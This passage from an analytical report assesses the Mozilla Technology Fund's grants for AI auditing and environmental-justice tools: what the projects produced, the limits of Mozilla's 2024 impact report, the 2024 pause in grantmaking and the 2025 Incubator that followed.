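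Mozilla's stated goal was to help projects "grow and become sustainable". Three months of a developer's time is enough to write documentation, add automated tests or finish a feature that users have long requested. But it doesn't provide lasting employment, and the money stopped after a year. Whether an award made a project more sustainable depended largely on how the team used it. Documentation and tests reduce later maintenance work and help volunteers take over some of it. A new feature often adds to that work, because someone has to maintain it after the grant ends. The scrapers that auditors described to Ojewale and colleagues are an extreme case, since they can break whenever a platform changes its pages.

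The grant terms allowed a team to make maintenance one of its agreed goals. The purpose of the Zeno grant, for example, included maintaining the software as well as adding features. MOSS had also supported maintenance, and its evaluators had praised this most.

The Foundation could have divided the $500,000 for 2024 among six projects instead of ten, giving each about $83,000. But there was a good argument for choosing ten. AI and environmental justice was a new subject, the call was open to some teams without a prototype, and nobody could know in advance which tools people would use. Small awards are a sensible way to find out, but they do little to sustain the projects that succeed unless more money follows. The fund had no second stage for such projects, and AI Forensics got its second award under a new theme that happened to suit it. The Foundation introduced larger second-stage awards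 only with the Mozilla Foundation Incubator, a funding and coaching program it launched in November 2025.

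## What the awards produced and what followed the third cohort

Most of the fund's 23 awards went to projects that already had software, data or a close precedent to build on, so a project's achievements often include work the award didn't pay for. The table follows Mozilla's three cohort announcements, the latest of which is the Mozilla Foundation's *These Mozilla awardees are building open-source AI tools that help, not harm* (2024), because the foundation's list of past awards omits Zeno and Sand Mining Watch.

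| Cohort | Project | Purpose | Already in place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Algowritten | Flagging sexism in written texts | Not stated |
| 2022 | TikTok Observatory | Detecting political censorship on TikTok | Similar tools for other platforms |
| 2022 | MAKHNO | Monitoring what social media platforms take down | Not stated |
| 2022 | TheirTube, later TheirTok | Showing what a platform recommends to different users | The YouTube version |
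| 2022 | Fair EVA | Testing voice recognition for bias | Not stated |
| 2023 | Reward Reports | Comparing a system's behaviour with its designers' expectations | A year of development |
| 2023 | Evaluation Harness | Testing language models | The testing software |
| 2023 | AI Risk Checklists | Sharing lists of risks among auditors | The AI Incident Database |
| 2023 | CrossOver | Recording what platforms recommend in different countries | A pilot in Belgium |
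| 2023 | AI Forensics | Investigating TikTok and YouTube recommendations | Most of the tools |
| 2023 | Zeno | Exploring how AI models behave | The software |
| 2023 | Countering Tenant Screening | Collecting screening reports and rejected renters' experiences | Not stated |
| 2023 | Gigbox | Auditing gig-work platforms with workers' data | Not stated |
| 2024 | MethaneMapper | Finding methane leaks in aerial images | The detection tool |
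| 2024 | Amazon Mining Watch | Finding gold mines in satellite images | A public website |
| 2024 | CodeCarbon | Estimating the carbon emissions of running code | The software, begun in 2020 |
| 2024 | Sand Mining Watch | Mapping sand mining in rivers | Not stated |
| 2024 | Zeus | Measuring and reducing the energy use of AI models | The software |
| 2024 | Public Utility Data Liberation | Cleaning and publishing energy data | The data pipeline |
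| 2024 | Air quality forecasts for Asunción | Giving residents pollution forecasts | Forecasting models |
| 2024 | Ecological mapping in Kenya | Helping a community respond to a proposed nuclear reactor | Software from two ocean projects |
| 2024 | Text messages for the Mau community | Sharing conservation knowledge by phone | Not stated |
| 2024 | AirQo | Estimating pollution in seven African cities from satellite data | Not stated |

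A team marked "not stated" may still have started with a prototype, since the calls usually required one. For many of the other teams, Mozilla described the whole project without specifying what the award would add. The Paraguayan award is an exception. Fernanda Carlés and the National University of Asunción already had models that forecast air quality six and twelve hours ahead, with stated accuracies of 91% and 86%, but residents had no way to use them. The award was for a public web application.

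Later news from Mozilla suggests that some teams did what they planned. Check First, the Finnish team behind CrossOver, wanted to extend its Belgian pilot to seven more countries, and by July 2023 it was investigating recommendations in eight French-speaking countries and regions. AirQo opened a public competition in March 2024 to predict air pollution from satellite data and shared the results that June.

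### The TikTok Observatory

Mozilla makes its boldest claims about the TikTok Observatory. Tracking.Exposed, the team behind it, took part in two of the five awards in 2022. It ran the Observatory itself and worked on MAKHNO with the Hermes Center and the Open Observatory of Network Interference. It returned in 2023 under the new name AI Forensics.

TikTok had no public API (an official way for outside programs to request data), so researchers had to build their own tools to collect what users saw. The Observatory was meant to let people report videos or hashtags they suspected TikTok of "shadow-banning", or hiding without telling anyone. The software would then test those suspicions systematically.

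Jayasuriya (2024) writes in *Impact Story* that the team was already collecting data when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Less than a month later it reported that TikTok was blocking 95% of content for users in Russia. Two more reports that year found that pro-war content had become dominant there and that TikTok appeared to be promoting it.

The first report must have drawn heavily on earlier work. The Foundation had probably chosen the project only by the end of December 2021, less than three months before the report came out. The team could move that fast because it had studied recommendation systems for years and had built similar tools for Facebook and other platforms. But Mozilla was the first funder to back the TikTok project, and the team credits the award with letting it build the auditing software. The award most likely paid for adapting a tested method to a new platform,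 just before the results became urgent.

The effect of the reports is less clear. Jayasuriya writes that the work was evidence when Congress called TikTok's chief executive to testify. The team itself mentions a lesser response, a formal letter in which a group of US senators asked him to explain and fix the company's policy in Russia, though both may have happened. Jayasuriya and the team both say that TikTok changed its policy because of the investigations, but neither explains what it changed, and a company operating in a country at war had other reasons to revise its rules.

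The second award funded work to make the group's tools usable by other researchers, particularly in the Global South. According to the Mozilla Foundation (2023), most of the tools were already free software, but the code was hard to work with and poorly tested and documented. This is the sort of work auditors told Ojewale and colleagues they needed. Mozilla does not seem to have published how many outside researchers have used the tools.

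The effect of the money is easier to see with TheirTok, where the result was modest but came almost entirely from the award. When the Mozilla Foundation announced the award, the project was called TheirTube and already showed what YouTube recommended to viewers with different interests. The team used the award to build a new tool for TikTok, one of the first that could collect data from real, logged-in users. The team states in Jayasuriya's *Project Impact* (2024) that other artists and a PhD researcher have since used the tool.

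### Evaluation Harness and CodeCarbon

Evaluation Harness runs language models through sets of tests so that developers can compare them on the same terms. Before the award, its developers had been testing models on existing datasets, giving the models either no examples of a task or only a few. For the award period, they planned new multilingual datasets of people's judgements of summaries. A computer can easily mark a multiple-choice answer, but a text has many possible good summaries, so developers need human ratings to check whether an automatic score is meaningful.

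Most use of the harness, however widespread, is therefore little evidence of what Mozilla's $50,000 achieved. The better measure is whether the multilingual datasets were released and whether anyone tested models with them. Mozilla doesn't seem to have reported on either, although a year later the Mozilla Foundation's *The Data Futures Lab welcomes its 2024 Infrastructure Fund awardees* (2024) presented the harness as part of its network.

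CodeCarbon had an even longer history. It estimates how much electricity a computer's processors and memory use while a program runs, then multiplies this by the carbon intensity of the local power supply. If training a model takes 100 kilowatt-hours, it causes 5 kilograms of carbon dioxide emissions on a grid that emits 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, and 70 kilograms on a grid that emits 700 grams. A developer who sees both figures has a good reason to run the job on the cleaner grid.

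The team had been working on this since 2020, four years before it joined the fund. Mozilla did not specify in its announcement what the award would add. It later reported that developers in several countries were reusing the toolkit, but without figures from before and after 2024, nobody can say how much of that use the award caused.

### The impact report

Mozilla published its main assessment of the fund on 5 August 2024. Jayasuriya, who ran the fund, wrote the report and thanks Mozilla staff and contractors in its *Acknowledgements* for writing and feedback (Jayasuriya, 2024). It covers the results of only the first cohort, five of the 23 awards. The report is reliable on money, since the total it gives for the first cohort in *Overall MTF Impact Statistics* exactly matches the Foundation's tax return.

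The evidence for results is much weaker. Jayasuriya calls the cohort a success and reports that 80% of the projects gained contributors, 80% gained users and 80% became more sustainable. With only five projects, 80% means four, and one team's answer changes a figure by 20 percentage points. The teams reported these results themselves, and a project that gained one contributor counts the same as one that gained fifty.

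Only two of the five projects reported an increase in "inbound dependencies", meaning other software that relies on theirs. This figure is the lowest but also the most useful, because a new dependency means that another developer found the code worth using, while more contributors may only mean that a team spent its award on hiring. Jayasuriya (2024), in *Qualitative Measures*, concedes that Mozilla "did not see a huge downstream impact" from the cohort, apart from some reuse of its tools, especially those for collecting TikTok data.

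The teams' descriptions of their work are better evidence than the percentages. *2022 Impact Summary* (Jayasuriya, 2024) quotes Fair EVA, which paid contributors to improve its code, write user documentation and launch a database. Another team added systematic tests and removed unneeded software components. A third paid its senior developer in advance to maintain the system and its security for six months, a sensible way to stretch a one-year award. All of this is work the fund meant to support, though it doesn't prove that the projects lasted.

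Some of the quotations come from final reports to Mozilla. Jayasuriya adds that the fund deliberately gave teams more flexibility than MOSS, which had set contract-like milestones. Algowritten's team praised this balance of "accountability and trust". The praise was probably sincere, but teams that might apply for money again have little reason to complain to the funder.

Mozilla also counted publicity among the fund's results. Its goals for 2022, which it published on its wiki, included a 25% increase in press mentions of the bias-mitigation projects it supported. The first cohort appeared in The Washington Post, the Financial Times and the Dutch newspaper NRC. Press coverage is a reasonable measure for an investigation meant to put pressure on a platform, but a poor one for a library that helps developers test voice recognition.

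Jayasuriya's remarks suggest that the change of theme helped bring in more teams from poorer countries in 2024. The vast majority of first-year applications came from North America and Western Europe, and Jayasuriya suspects that bias and transparency in AI mattered less to people elsewhere in 2021.

The report came out 19 months after the end of 2022. Mozilla could have checked by then which of the five projects were still active, but it published no such check. Jayasuriya promised later reports on 2023 and beyond, but none seems to have appeared.

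### The pause in grantmaking

No fourth cohort followed. The two previous calls both opened in the first week of September, but the Foundation does not seem to have opened one in September 2024.

Shortly afterwards, on 30 October, the Foundation's executive director, Nabiha Syed, emailed staff about job cuts, according to It's FOSS's *Mozilla Boots Staff Yet Again, Advocacy Unit Shut Down* (2024). Silicon Republic's *Mozilla Foundation lays off 30pc of staff in division restructure* (2024) reported that the Foundation was cutting about 30% of its workforce. Brandon Borrman, Mozilla's vice president of communications, said this meant ending some of the Foundation's past work. He also said that advocacy would remain central even though the separate advocacy division was closing, according to Engadget's *Mozilla Foundation cuts 30 percent of its staff* (2024). The quoted statements do not mention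 the Mozilla Technology Fund.

It's FOSS, a small technology news site, reported that the Foundation had also closed its Global Programs division, which included the units for fellowships and awards. If that is right, the people who would have run a fourth round may have lost their jobs. But the division also included MozFest, and the Foundation later scheduled another festival for November 2025, so the closure did not end all of the division's work.

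The Mozilla Foundation states on its *What We Fund* page that new grantmaking programs are "currently on hold" while it develops a strategy. The page is undated, but it mentions fellows for 2025 and a hope of sharing plans during that year, so it probably dates from late 2024 or early 2025. Mozilla gives the new strategy as the reason for the pause and does not mention the layoffs. The layoffs probably made the pause longer or more complete, but they can't be the whole explanation if the fund had already missed its usual September opening.

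Mozilla seems never to have formally closed the fund. In early 2025 the Mozilla Foundation's *Funding the future of trustworthy tech* listed it with MOSS among the "past successes" that a new era of grantmaking would build on. But the Foundation's list of past awards still describes the fund in the present tense, and in December 2025 the page for MOSS, which was also dormant, still directed readers to the fund.

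In the early 2025 post, Mozilla also argued that too many good projects spent their time looking for the next grant. To change that, it proposed longer-term funding, closer work with other funders and perhaps its own version of an accelerator, a program that gives young companies money and intensive coaching. The post ends with "More TK", an editor's shorthand for text still to come.

### The Mozilla Foundation Incubator

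On 6 November 2025, the Mozilla Foundation introduced an experimental Incubator for projects stuck between a prototype and a lasting product (*Good tech needs more runway*, 2025). By then, the Foundation had a Global Grantmaking team reporting to the executive director, according to Mozilla's *Foundation* wiki page.

All four teams in the first Incubator cohort had received Mozilla awards in 2024. MethaneMapper, CodeCarbon and the air quality project in Asunción were in the fund's third cohort. The fourth, EDIA, had received its award from the Data Futures Lab. EDIA is a tool from Fundación Vía Libre in Argentina that lets communities look for stereotypes and discrimination in language models.

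The Incubator gave three of the fund's projects the second stage that the fund had lacked. Their selection shows that they were still active 21 months after Mozilla announced their first awards. It is not evidence about the other seven projects, some of which may have found money elsewhere or not needed coaching. Mozilla did not state how much the four teams received.

The next cohort, on democracy and AI, has published terms.

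| | Mozilla Technology Fund | Incubator, Democracy x AI cohort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theme | One for each call | One for each call |
| Stage of project | Usually a working prototype | Working technology that people already use |
| Applications | Open for about four weeks | Open for about five weeks, then full proposals from finalists |
| First award | Up to $50,000 for 12 months | $50,000 for 12 months |
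| Second award | None | $250,000 each for two projects |
| Number of projects | 5, 8 and 10 | 10 |
| Total | $233,390 to $500,000 a year | $1 million over two years |

Under the terms the Mozilla Foundation (2025) announced that November, half of the $1 million funds ten first awards of $50,000 each, and the other half funds two larger awards of $250,000 each. A project that wins both receives $300,000, as much as the Foundation had originally announced for an entire cohort of the fund. If a developer costs $150,000 a year, the second award would pay for 20 months of work, compared with four months for a full award from the fund.

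This deals with the fund's most obvious weakness, but only for two teams out of ten. The other eight will be roughly where the fund's recipients were after their year, unless Mozilla's coaching and introductions to other funders lead to more money. The Incubator's two stages are called the Build Track and the Sustain Track. The Mozilla Foundation says Build Track money can go toward reducing technical debt as well as finding users, so the new program can still fund maintenance.

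The Incubator's entry requirement is stricter than the fund's. On the application form, the Mozilla Foundation asked for technology that had moved beyond a prototype and had users, "even if your community is still small". Some teams the fund accepted would have struggled to qualify, especially in 2024, when it was willing to consider ideas from experienced teams. Jayasuriya had counted the fund's "risky bets" on new projects among its strengths. The Incubator takes less of that risk, which is reasonable for a program that may put $300,000 into one project, but prototypes still need funding from others.

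According to the listings site Opportunities for Youth (2026), applications were open from 12 February to 16 March 2026, and Mozilla planned to announce its choices on 1 June. In mid-June the Incubator's page still listed the announcement as coming soon. Mozilla has since chosen ten projects from 1,073 applications in 114 countries, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Democracy x AI Cohort*. About one application in 107 succeeded, compared with about one in 50 for the Data Futures Lab's 2024 awards, which were also worth up to $50,000 and drew just over 250 applications for five places.

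About 44% of the Democracy x AI applications were about trust in institutions and their accountability. Mozilla also lists the auditing and governance of AI systems among the most competitive areas, three years after the fund devoted a cohort to audit tools.
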